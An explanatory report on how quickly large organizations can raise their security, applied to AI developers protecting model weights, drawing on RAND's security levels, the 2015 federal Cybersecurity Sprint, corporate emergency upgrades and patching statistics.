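# How quickly large organizations can raise their security

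## What raising security involves, and why its speed matters to AI plans

Large organizations protect what they own with locks, passwords, software updates, background checks and people who watch for intruders. An organization's security posture is how well these measures together let it prevent, detect and recover from attacks. Most organizations improve their posture gradually, and a few do it quickly, usually after a break-in. The speed of such an upgrade has become a planning question for companies that build advanced AI: how long would a developer take to protect its model if it learned today that the model was worth a state's best effort to steal? In the 2025 policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thought the United States was still years away from being able to provide that protection.

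A thief would be after the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains that stealing them avoids the expense of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's general design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words of output. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that a thief can also strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

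A developer can't take back a stolen copy of a model's weights, so protection that arrives even a week after the theft helps only later models. The time an upgrade takes therefore matters as much as its quality. Because weights are huge, a developer can keep them in a few places and notice when someone tries to move them. The know-how behind them is harder to protect. In a follow-up report, RAND described it as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a developer that has secured its weights may still be leaking the knowledge used to make them.

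### Hardening on a trigger

Strong protection costs money and slows research. A developer whose models are not yet dangerous may therefore plan to harden on trigger, which means keeping ordinary security for now and promising to raise it later. The trigger is the event or test result that obliges the developer to start hardening, or to have finished it. Karnofsky calls the general form an if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place or delay its work. In his main example, the trigger is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then secure the weights well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, and should not even store the model if it cannot do so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these commitments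 a key part of the safety frameworks that leading developers publish.

If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can sign the same one. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades off gives up little beyond the cost of testing, and someone who expects them next year can expect the protections to start then. Painter (2025), the policy director of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described a practical benefit too in his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He had seen companies hire more security staff once managers realized that weak security could one day delay their next model.

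Whether the plan is any good depends on two lengths of time. Hardening time runs from the decision to upgrade until the new protection covers what it must cover and has passed a test. Warning time runs from the trigger until the organization needs the protection. If a developer decides on the day of the trigger, harden on trigger works when

hardening time ≤ warning time,

and when it does not, the weights sit exposed for the difference. A developer with a ten-month hardening time and four months of warning has a six-month gap. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in the Carnegie Endowment paper: dangerous capabilities might emerge quickly while the protections take a long time to develop.

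A developer can try to close the gap by setting the trigger early, so that it goes off when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. This adds only as much warning time as AI progress takes to get from that point to the capability itself. The developer can also pause, which gives it plenty of time to secure models it hasn't trained yet. A pause does much less to protect the model that set off the trigger, because its weights already exist and stay on the developer's servers unless the developer deletes them. Bengio and colleagues note that some published frameworks include deletion, while others include only a pause in development. At a small company, raising security may itself require pausing research. Painter reported a conversation about companies with fewer than 30 employees at the front of AI research, in which the worry was that the whole team might have to drop its research to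 put the security in place.

### The attackers and the five levels

An estimate of how long it takes to raise security means little unless it specifies which attackers the security must keep out. The usual scale is RAND's five security levels for protecting AI model weights, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity besides the password |
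| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the organization's own insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a network with no outside connection |

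Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. RAND calls for two independent barriers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that a state attacker will already know ways through some of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top level, describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

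In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some still much lower. This was her own impression, since developers do not publish their security levels.

The scale rests on expert judgement, mainly from 32 interviews. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but far less about SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So when someone forecasts that a company could reach SL4 by a given date, both the schedule and whether the finished work would provide the intended protection are uncertain.

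### Six layers of work

Moving up the scale means changing quite different things, grouped here into six layers and ordered roughly by how many other people the security team has to wait for.

For settings and patches, administrators turn off unneeded services, tighten options and install software makers' fixes for known flaws. Changing credentials involves every employee. The strong version is phishing-resistant authentication, which means signing in with a hardware key, smart card or passkey that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. Each person has to receive one, register it and know what to do after losing it. To change the network architecture, engineers restrict which machines can reach each other and rewrite the software that relied on the earlier, more open access. A common goal is zero trust, a design that checks the user and device on every request and grants no access just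 for being inside the company network. SL5 would also change daily work. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers could no longer write and run code interactively next to the most sensitive weights, because all code there would first have to pass testing and be digitally signed.

The remaining layers are slower to start. Staff vetting requires the organization to decide which jobs touch the weights, investigate the people who hold them and move those who do not pass. Private companies lack some of the powers that governments use for vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet staff well enough alone. Contractors have to build rooms with unbroken walls, no windows, double-door entrances and shielding against stray radio signals, preferably designed in from the beginning. Securing hardware and supplies depends on other companies. A developer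 must persuade chip makers to add protections before they send a design to the factory, then wait for the chips and test samples. It must also hold subcontractors to the same rules.

Hardening takes as long as the slowest layer if separate teams work on all six layers at once, and as long as all six combined if one team takes them in turn. RAND generally advises organizations to finish one level properly before spending on the next, but says those that must climb several levels within a few years should begin the slow measures immediately, alongside the easy ones. The draft SL5 standard covers only slow measures of this kind, which it says "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Its stated hope is that developers who prepare will be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, not counting the years of preparation.

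The security layers that can be raised quickly give considerable protection against lesser attackers, even while the slower ones are unfinished. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and judges that eight of them are likely to be feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders, so a company concerned about criminals can leave those eight for later. But a state can choose among all 38, and RAND's experts held that extra spending against hacking does not make up for a gap in physical security or for an employee who takes bribes. A company is therefore not secure against states until its slowest layer is in place.

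### Where the clock stops

Two people can truthfully give times for the same security upgrade that differ by a factor of fifty, because they measure to different endpoints. One endpoint is when the first measure is in place. Another is when most systems have it, which depends on coverage, the share of users, machines or systems a protection applies to. A third is when the organization has finished the long tail, the last, unusual systems and users, which take a disproportionate share of the time. The fourth is when a capable attacker has tested the protection and failed to get through.

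A hypothetical company with 20,000 user accounts decides on 1 January to require hardware keys for every sign-in. Ten days later, its 200 administrators have them. By the end of March, 18,000 accounts (90%) have them. The other 2,000 belong to contractors, shared laboratory machines and old programs that cannot accept a key, and the company needs until the end of the following February, month 14, to convert or close them. It then hires testers, who get in by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a key. The company takes until the end of month 19 to fix the help desk's procedure and repeat the test.

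This company could announce that it hardened its sign-ins in ten days, three months, fourteen months or nineteen months, depending on which milestone it counted. It converted the first 18,000 accounts at 6,000 a month and the last 2,000 at about 180 a month, though the slowdown wasn't due to a lack of effort. If its warning time was six months, it finished three months early by the 90% measure but thirteen months late by the definition of hardening time, which includes the test. At the six-month mark, around 1,450 accounts still had no key.

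The risk from accounts without a key depends on the attacker. When nine in ten accounts have a key, a criminal who tries accounts at random will usually hit one of those and may well go elsewhere, but a patient attacker will look for an account without one. High coverage is therefore decent evidence of protection at SL2 but poor evidence at SL4 or SL5.

How much the final test shows also depends on who runs it. For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with access to the design and code, and for SL4 it wants testers with experience of intelligence agencies. Nevo proposed quarterly test attacks led by American military and intelligence agencies, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials, because commercial testers cannot reproduce what a state does. Passing an ordinary commercial test is therefore weak evidence that a company meets SL5.

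The invented company was also lucky to start with no intruder in its network. An organization that raises its security because of a break-in must also remove the intruder, close every foothold, and revoke every stolen credential. New keys do not help much if the intruder has already set up a hidden way back in. According to RAND, the most advanced intruders mostly go undiscovered for years, so an organization that believes its network is free of intruders may be wrong.

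### Limits of the evidence

Most of what is publicly known about upgrade times comes from organizations that suffered a breach, because those are the ones investigators, auditors and journalists write about. It is hard to say whether this makes upgrades look faster or slower than they would otherwise be. A breach frees up money and silences objections, which should speed up the work, but a breached organization probably had more to repair and also had to remove an intruder. An AI developer acting on a worrying test result would have no intruder to remove, but it would also lack the push that the shock of a breach provides.

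Most of the figures are also self-reported, and an organization that chooses its own stopping point has an incentive to choose an early one. Bengio and colleagues found only limited external assessment of whether AI developers follow their own frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

Security failures often stay secret. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. From outside, an upgrade that a foreign intelligence service secretly defeated looks the same as one that worked. Public records are therefore a fair guide to how fast organizations install protections, but a much weaker guide to how fast they become safe from a state attacker. At SL5, there may be no finished example to time. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced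 AI systems and defend them against such an attacker.

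## Emergency measures finished within days or months

In the summer of 2015 the US government gave its agencies 30 days to fix their worst security weaknesses, and then published each agency's progress. The order followed a theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records. The thieves took data on more than 22 million people, including applicants for background checks, according to the news site FedScoop. OPM had stepped up its network monitoring in March 2014, but Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) describes how an attacker planted malicious software undetected two months later. At the time, 99% of OPM's users needed only a password to log in.

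The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) argued that OPM could have significantly delayed or reduced the theft by also requiring a smart card. But the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2015) said the attack may have been impossible to prevent even on the most advanced network.

### The 30-day sprint

OPM reported the intrusion in April 2015 to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' security, according to OMB's later Senate testimony. About two months later, on 12 June, Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, ordered what he called a Cybersecurity Sprint across the government.

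A White House *FACT SHEET* set out four orders. Agencies had to search their systems for traces of known attackers, patch critical flaws without delay, and limit the number and powers of privileged users, the administrators whose accounts can change settings, create other accounts or read other people's data. They also had to "dramatically accelerate" their use of multi-factor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof of identity. For most staff this meant the Personal Identity Verification card, a smart card unlocked with a PIN.

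Scott told reporters on 9 July that use of two-factor sign-on had risen by 20% in the first ten days, according to Nextgov's *Here's Everything the White House Says It's Done on Cyber in 2015* (2015). The White House published the final results in *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*. Use of strong authentication, meaning the card or something equivalent, had risen from 42% to 72% among users at civilian agencies and from 33% to nearly 75% among privileged users.

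Both starting figures came from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the gain may have come before 12 June. The totals also leave out the Defense Department, which is large enough to shift the average. Most of its ordinary users already logged in with cards, but most of its administrators did not. OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016) has another series that appears to include Defense. In that series, the share of all users with strong authentication rose only from 72% in early 2015 to 83% that autumn.

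Results varied widely among agencies. Defense Daily reported that 14 of the 24 largest met the goal of strong authentication for 75% of all users. OPM reached 97%. At the Department of Energy, the share of ordinary users with strong authentication fell from 34% to 11% during the sprint. The table shows the figures for privileged users at six agencies. The July figures are from Defense Daily and the others are from OMB.

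| Agency | Privileged users with strong authentication, autumn 2014 | End of sprint, July 2015 | November 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| State | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0% | 84% | 97% |
| Justice | 27% | 83% | 65% |
| Defense | 38% | 58% | 51% |
| Energy | 25% | 13% | 7% |

Three of the six agencies had a lower score in November than in July, so the July scores did not reliably predict the November ones. It is unclear whether the three agencies let people go back to passwords or counted more carefully the second time.

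The other orders took longer than 30 days to carry out. All of the largest agencies had finished searching for traces of attackers by 31 July, and 23 of the 24 had finished reviewing their privileged users by 31 August. Patching had started earlier, because on 21 May the Department of Homeland Security had told civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days of being notified. Its scans found 363 such flaws that day, 140 on 1 July, 55 on 1 September and 3 on 7 December. The count fell by about 60% in six weeks and was close to zero five months later, though new flaws kept appearing.

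### Eleven years of smart cards

The sprint took much longer than 30 days if the time spent introducing the identity cards is included. President George W. Bush ordered a common card for federal staff and contractors in 2004, and the technical standard followed in 2006, according to Biometric Update's *Federal agencies slow to adopt two factor authentication*. Agencies had until 27 October 2008 to issue the cards. In January of that year, Nextgov's *HSPD-12 credentials still few and far between* (2008) reported that fewer than 1% of the 4.3 million employees who needed a card had one.

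Agencies missed the deadline by a wide margin. By mid-2009, 58.6% of employees had identity cards, according to Nextgov's *Gov ID card program enters new phase* (2009). By June 2011, 88% of employees and 81% of contractors had them, almost five million cards in all, according to SecureIDNews' *White House demands agencies actually use PIV cards*. Agencies had to check each person's background as well as print the card, and people in remote offices sometimes had to travel to collect theirs.

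Most of those people then carried the card without using it to log in. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined eight agencies in *Personal ID Verification* (2011) and found substantial progress in issuing cards but limited progress in using them to get into computer systems. Agencies had not made logging in with the card a priority, and several had no procedure for employees who turned up without one, so they could not easily make card log-in compulsory.

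Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells this kind of work to agencies, described the situation just before the sprint in *Addressing Cyber Threats*. Many systems could already accept a card but still accepted a password too. Administrators' accounts had fallen behind because agencies often kept them in a separate directory, under names that did not match the ones on the cards. Some agencies got around this by giving administrators a second card.

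The government took about seven years to issue cards to most people, and four more to get 42% of civilian users logging in with them. It then raised that share by 30 percentage points in little more than a month, largely by making card logins compulsory. This is encouraging for an AI developer that plans to tighten security once a trigger is reached, but only if the developer does the equivalent of the first seven years' work beforehand, because the government's example doesn't show that the whole job can be done in 30 days.

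### The remaining quarter

Progress slowed sharply after July. Agencies had added 30 percentage points by the end of the sprint, but they added only about nine in the next four months. *Modernizing Federal Cybersecurity* (Scott, 2015) put civilian use at just over 80% on 30 October, and OMB's figure for 16 November was 81%. The targets were then 85% of ordinary users and 100% of privileged ones.

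A year later the agencies were still short of the targets. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress*, with data up to November 2016, gives 81% for ordinary users and 89% for privileged users across 89 agencies. Only 40 of the 89 had met either target. It is unclear whether ordinary users had made any progress over the year. The same report gives 62% for them in 2015, whereas OMB had earlier reported 81% for the large civilian agencies alone. Adding 66 small agencies seems unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap, so OMB may also have changed how it counted.

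Some of the remaining users were hard to move to strong authentication because of the computers they used or how briefly they were employed. NASA tested off-the-shelf software for its Apple computers in May 2015, found that it did not meet the requirements, and told GAO that it knew of no product in the federal government that would. It gave no date for a solution and still had none in January 2018. The Department of Agriculture had many employees who stayed for six months or less, and it had to set up an alternative credential for them. At the end of the sprint, 35% of the department's users had strong authentication.

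The percentages also described a rather shallow kind of coverage. OPM's figure was 97%, and its auditors did find that about 97% of the laptops it issued required a card. But until the autumn of 2015, a person in an OPM building could plug in a personal computer and join the network with a password. The auditors concluded that very few users, if any, technically had to use a card to get onto the network. OPM closed this loophole early in the fiscal year that began that October, at least two months after the White House had published the sprint's results. Even then, none of OPM's 46 major applications required a card, so an intruder on the network could still try passwords on each of them.

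The Department of Transportation had the same gap. In November 2015 it reported that log-in cards covered all its privileged users and 97% of its other users. Its Office of Inspector General counted systems instead of people, and found that the department had moved 39 of its 460 systems to multi-factor log-in as of May 2016 (*Report Required by Cybersecurity Act of 2015 Section 406*, 2016). Officials blamed unclear guidance, tight budgets and a shortage of staff to oversee the change. They also said confusion over the reporting rules had led offices to underreport converted systems, so the true number was probably somewhat higher.

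There is little statistical evidence that the sprint kept more intruders out. OMB pointed out that incidents that cards might have prevented fell from 7,450 in the second quarter of fiscal 2015 to 6,314 in the fourth. But there were only 6,390 in the first quarter, when fewer people used cards, so the fall may well be ordinary variation. Nobody appears to have tested the new log-ins across the whole government with a simulated attack, so the sprint never finished by the definition of hardening time used here, which includes a test.

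### Shellshock at Google and security keys at Twitter

Companies with uniform equipment can move faster than this. On the morning of 24 September 2014, Google learned of Shellshock, a flaw in bash, a program that runs typed commands on many servers. The flaw let attackers run any command on a vulnerable machine remotely, and attacks began the same day. *Design for a Changing Landscape*, a chapter by Google engineers Kaczorowski, Lunney and colleagues in a book on building secure systems, describes the episode.

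A corrected version of bash already existed, so the job was to install it everywhere without breaking anything. Google's response team sorted its machines by risk and by how easy they were to fix:

- A huge number of production servers were low risk, and automated software could update them. Google tested the patch and then sent it out much faster than usual, skipping the normal long phases.
- Many employee workstations were at higher risk, but they were also easy to patch quickly.
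- A small number of nonstandard servers and inherited systems were at high risk and needed manual work. The response team wrote to each group that owned such machines with instructions and tracked who had finished.

Automation therefore could not reach the machines in greatest danger. Google's team also wrote a scanner to find vulnerable machines inside its own network, and used it to finish the repairs. Kaczorowski and colleagues give no date for the last repair. They generally advise spreading even an urgent patch over hours or days, because a faulty patch sent everywhere at once can cause an outage worse than the flaw. They also recommend that any team choosing nonstandard software be responsible for patching it.

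Changing how people log in takes longer, since every employee has to do something. After attackers tricked some of its staff by phone in July 2020, Twitter gave physical security keys to 5,500 employees. The rollout took three months, according to InfoQ, a news site for software developers. Twitter bought a standard model and let people register their own keys. The manufacturer shipped directly to staff in the United States, Canada and most of Europe, and Twitter shipped in bulk to regional distributors for everyone else. Staff whose parcels went missing during the pandemic could buy a key locally and check online that it was genuine.

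Twitter had also announced a cutover date in advance. By that date about 90% of staff had registered a key, and Twitter switched off the old log-in method without waiting for the rest. It could do this in one step because its internal systems already used a single log-in service. Federal agencies had no such shared service, and the Department of Transportation had to convert its 460 systems more or less one at a time. The three months cover only the rollout, not the time Twitter took to decide on it, and InfoQ's account does not mention any test attack on the new system.

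### Stopping normal work

Three organizations went further and suspended their ordinary business. The Danish shipping company Maersk was forced to on 27 June 2017, when a destructive program called NotPetya, which had spread from Ukrainian accounting software, wiped computers across its global network. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. He would normally have expected that to take six months. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

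Ten days is remarkably fast for rebuilding a network on that scale, but Maersk was mostly restoring what it had before, with some improvements. It was also lucky. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account of the attack in *Wired*, the company lost nearly every copy of the directory its network used to identify users. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before NotPetya could reach it. The ten days were also possible partly because the attack had already stopped the business, so nobody had to argue about taking a working system offline.

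In early 2002, after a run of embarrassing worms, Microsoft chose to halt the work of about 8,500 Windows engineers so that they could take security training and search their code for flaws. That July, Bill Gates told customers that the company had planned on 30 days, needed nearly twice as long, and spent more than $100 million. Two months was enough to change how the engineers worked, but not to find every flaw in a product as large as Windows. Windows Server 2003, which came out of this effort, still contained a serious flaw that it shared with older versions, and the Blaster worm exploited it in August 2003.

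The shutdown at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, went worst. In July 2004 two computer disks with classified data seemed to be missing and a laser injured a student's eye, so the director, Pete Nanos, suspended almost all work. Staff reviewed their procedures and restarted in stages, beginning with the least risky activities. Some of the most hazardous work stayed suspended into early 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost at about $120 million, while a federal estimate was about $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only made out inventory labels for them.

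A shutdown takes effect faster than any other measure here, reducing the number of people handling secrets from the first day. But Los Alamos still had to work out what was wrong and fix it, which took months while the laboratory stood idle. An AI developer that paused its research would also have to find and fix its security problems, and its existing weights could still be stolen in the meantime.

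### What the fast cases had in common

This section includes these cases because they were quick, so a feature they share is weak evidence of what made them quick unless some slower effort lacked it. Four features meet that condition reasonably well.

Emergency measures can move quickly when the equipment already exists. OMB's *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015) called the smart card an existing solution that agencies could adopt immediately, and Google had a corrected version of bash on the first day. When the same government had a presidential order and a fixed deadline but no cards, it had equipped fewer than 1% of its employees after more than three years. NASA had the same problem on a smaller scale with its Apple computers. Twitter's case suggests that an organization can wait to order equipment until it needs it if the product is standard, though 5,500 keys are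 a much smaller order than five million cards that require background checks. A developer can buy security keys now and store them, but it cannot do the same with the special chips needed for the highest security levels.

Formal authority did not achieve much unless someone in charge followed up. OMB had told agencies in 2011 to make their systems require the card by the start of fiscal 2012, but OPM's major applications still did not do so in late 2015. The sprint added a 30-day reporting deadline and a public scorecard, which made it awkward to be near the bottom. Even these did not work at the Department of Energy, where contractors run most of the laboratories and headquarters has less direct control over how people log in. Maersk also had a good plan but nobody pushing it. Greenberg reports that before NotPetya the company had approved and funded a redesign of its network security, but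 senior IT managers' bonuses did not depend on it, and the work did not go ahead.

Willingness to accept disruption mainly helps an organization that already knows what it wants to install. Twitter switched off its old log-in while roughly a tenth of its staff were still unregistered. Before 2015, most federal agencies avoided such disruption by leaving passwords in place, so for years attackers could bypass the cards that staff had been given. Los Alamos was very willing to accept disruption, so willingness cannot be sufficient by itself.

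*A narrow goal.* This may matter most for AI developers, because moving up several of RAND's security levels is a broad job. OPM attempted a narrow upgrade and a broad one in the same year. While switching its laptops to cards, it also set out to build a new technical environment, known as the Shell, and move all its systems there. Its auditors expected the move to take "probably many years". OPM had suspended its regular security reviews until the systems moved. The auditors called this an extremely poor decision, because up to 23 major systems would run without a thorough check of their defences. Scott similarly wrote that the government-wide plan that followed the sprint would put the existing house in order but "does not re-architect the house".

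## Statistics on how fast known software flaws are fixed

Emergency campaigns are single cases that people write about because they were unusual. Patching is the one security task that researchers have timed across thousands of organizations. It is also about as narrow as an upgrade can be, because the software's maker has already written the fix and the organization only has to install it. Yet in the largest recent dataset, about a third of the patching was still not done four weeks after a public warning that attackers were using the flaw.

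### How researchers time a patch

Most of the figures come from firms that sell scanning software. The software lists the programs on each of a customer's machines, compares them with a public register of known flaws, and repeats the check regularly. One flaw on one machine counts as an instance. The instance opens when a scan first finds the flaw and closes when a later scan no longer finds it.

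Many studies count only the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws with confirmed attacks. In February 2026 the catalog held 1,517 of the 315,354 flaws ever published, or about one in 200, according to *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) by Qualys, which sells scanning and patching software.

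The simplest statistic is the median time to close an instance of a flaw, which is the time within which half of the closed instances were fixed. It can mislead because it leaves out instances that are still open. A company that patched half its machines in a week and abandoned the rest would report a median of under a week. A survival curve avoids this problem by tracking every instance from the start and showing the share still open after 7 days, 28 days and so on.

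Scans miss machines that an organization has forgotten it owns, and organizations that pay for scanning probably patch better than those that do not. An unfixed flaw may be harmless, for instance if a firewall blocks the attack, and a patch does not remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

### The newest datasets

Qualys has tracked KEV flaws in more than 10,000 organizations over four yearly cycles, each running from November to October. The table shows the share of instances still open after CISA added the flaw to its list.

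| Cycle ending October | Instances | Open after 7 days | 28 days | 91 days | 364 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 121 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 296 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

Organizations fixed known flaws faster until 2024, then lost about a year's progress. This slowdown is not visible in the figures for closed instances. The median time to close was 9 days from detection in both of the last two cycles, and the average fell from 32 days to 24.

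The 9% in the bottom right corner is provisional because, as Qualys acknowledges, it watched the later flaws for less time. A flaw that CISA listed in the summer of 2025 could not have been open for a year when Qualys published these figures in May 2026. The 5% to 7% from the previous two cycles is a safer estimate of the share that organizations leave unpatched for at least a year. Some of those instances closed later, so the share they never fix is a little smaller.

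Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), for which Qualys supplied data, gives figures that look much worse. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organizations, and the median organization had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

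Verizon probably counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organization has dealt with it on every machine, which would make the two sets of numbers compatible. If each machine had an independent 9% chance of staying unpatched, an organization with 15 affected machines would have a 0.91¹⁵, or about 24%, chance of having fixed them all. In practice, unpatched flaws cluster on particular kinds of machine, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how organizations can patch 91% of machines while fully fixing only 26% of flaws. The 26% figure matters more when an attacker needs only one way in.

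Patching speed varies greatly with the kind of machine. In a separate set of 52 heavily exploited flaws, Qualys found median patching times under 14 days for laptops and other staff devices, where automatic updating is common. For servers and network equipment, the medians often ran to months, including 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment. Tenable (2025), another scanning firm, examined 17 flaws in VPNs and other devices at the edge of company networks for Verizon's previous report. Using over 160 million data points, it also found that patching often lagged by months.

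### Why the first week is slow

The share of instances still open a week after detection has stayed between 58% and 63.5% in all four cycles. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon's analysts suggested the data might show a kind of "speed of light" for patching. Qualys, which sells automation, calls this limit a human ceiling and concludes that organizations need to automate.

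The limit may be real, but a shortage of staff doesn't explain it very well. Organizations closed about 10 million instances in the week after listing in the first cycle and about 93 million in the fourth, while the total grew almost eightfold. If teams could only close a fixed number, the share closed in that week would have fallen sharply. One decision can update thousands of machines, so the number of instances exaggerates the labour involved. Qualys also mentions testing, approvals and fixed maintenance windows, which would slow a large batch of patches about as much as a small one. If these are the main delays, an organization in a hurry would gain more from permission to interrupt normal work than from extra staff. Twitter allowed such an interruption when it switched off its old log-in on a set date.

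### When attacks begin

Attackers often exploit a flaw before organizations start patching it. According to figures from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, quoted by Qualys, first exploitation came a mean of 1 day before disclosure in 2024 and 7 days before in 2025. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few very early attacks can make the mean much earlier.

Attackers exploited 26 of the 52 flaws in Qualys's set before disclosure and another three on the day they were disclosed. The table gives six examples from the set.

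| Flaw | First known attack, relative to disclosure | Average time to patch |
|---|---|---|
| WinRAR, a file-compression program | 110 days before | 137 days |
| Follina, in a Microsoft support tool | 30 days before | 55 days |
| Cisco IOS XE | 30 days before | 263 days |
| Spring4Shell, in a toolkit for web applications | 2 days before | 266 days |
| UnRAR, a file-extraction tool | 70 days after | 178 days |
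| Oracle WebLogic | 71 days after | 242 days |

In 88% of the 52 cases, the average organization patched the flaw after attackers had first exploited it. That comparison is a bit harsh, because it measures the average organization against the first attack on anyone. Qualys also picked flaws with well-documented attack dates, which favours famous ones.

The first victims are usually few and carefully chosen. Hackers linked to China used the Follina flaw against Tibetan organizations weeks before it became public. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware gangs came later. An ordinary company therefore often has more time than the date of the first attack suggests. A developer of advanced AI shouldn't count on this extra time, because it is the sort of target a state would pick early.

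### From a survival curve to exposed machines

A survival curve gives the share of machines exposed on the day attacks begin. Let S(t) be the share still unpatched t days after disclosure, and let attacks begin on day T. Then

share exposed = S(T) if T is after disclosure, and 100% if T is before it,

assuming that the maker releases a patch at disclosure and nobody can install one earlier. Qualys's average organization had about 400 machines with the Follina flaw. It had 79% of them still unpatched after 7 days, 57% after 14 and 42% after 23. About 90 machines remained on day 55, 65 on day 91 and 15 after a year.

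The attackers started 30 days early, so all 400 machines were exposed. If they had started on day 14, 57% of the machines, or 228, would have been exposed. If they had waited 71 days, as they did with WebLogic, about 79 machines, or one in five, would have been exposed, based on a straight line between the day-55 and day-91 figures.

Counting each exposed machine once per day gives about 33,000 machine-days, some 12,000 of them before disclosure. An organization that patched every machine within minutes of the announcement would still have had more than a third of the exposure, and it could have avoided that part only with defences that do not depend on knowing the flaw.

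The table of KEV flaws has to be read differently, because CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have started. Organizations had patched about 14% of instances before the listing, so about 86% were still unpatched when the US government confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

### Binding deadlines

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch. Its Binding Operational Directive 19-02 (2019) gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days for the next most serious class. Directive 22-01 (2021) created the KEV catalog and generally allowed two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. Organizations in the Qualys data had not fixed roughly half of their instances after two weeks, but very few of them are federal agencies, so this is weak evidence of whether agencies complied.

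Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, replaced both. According to CISA, agencies must now rank flaws by whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. In designated cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. Under the older approach, an agency could patch a machine on time and leave an attacker inside it. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA linked the change to AI increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time available to fix them.

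Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the tightest timelines, so nobody can have measured their effect yet. The order has already disrupted the schedule of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP had planned to make new rules for detecting and fixing flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It now considers monthly scans, which most of its older approved services run, to be insufficient, and says CISA will not accept slow adoption.

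The best sign that deadlines work is still the steep fall in agencies' critical flaws after the May 2015 order to patch them within 30 days. But that record has no comparison group, and the Cybersecurity Sprint began three weeks after the order, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the deadline. A deadline also does little about a flaw that attackers exploit before CISA lists it, or one that has no patch.

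### The flood of 2026

Verizon's and Qualys's data end in the autumn of 2025, before AI systems began finding flaws in very large numbers. The change is clearest in Microsoft's monthly security releases. Microsoft fixed around 100 flaws a month in 2025. In June 2026 it fixed nearly 200, a record at the time, as the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes* (2026).

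| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| June | nearly 200 |
| July | more than 570 |
| August | 398 |
| September | 974 |
| October | more than 1,400 |
| November | 1,093 |

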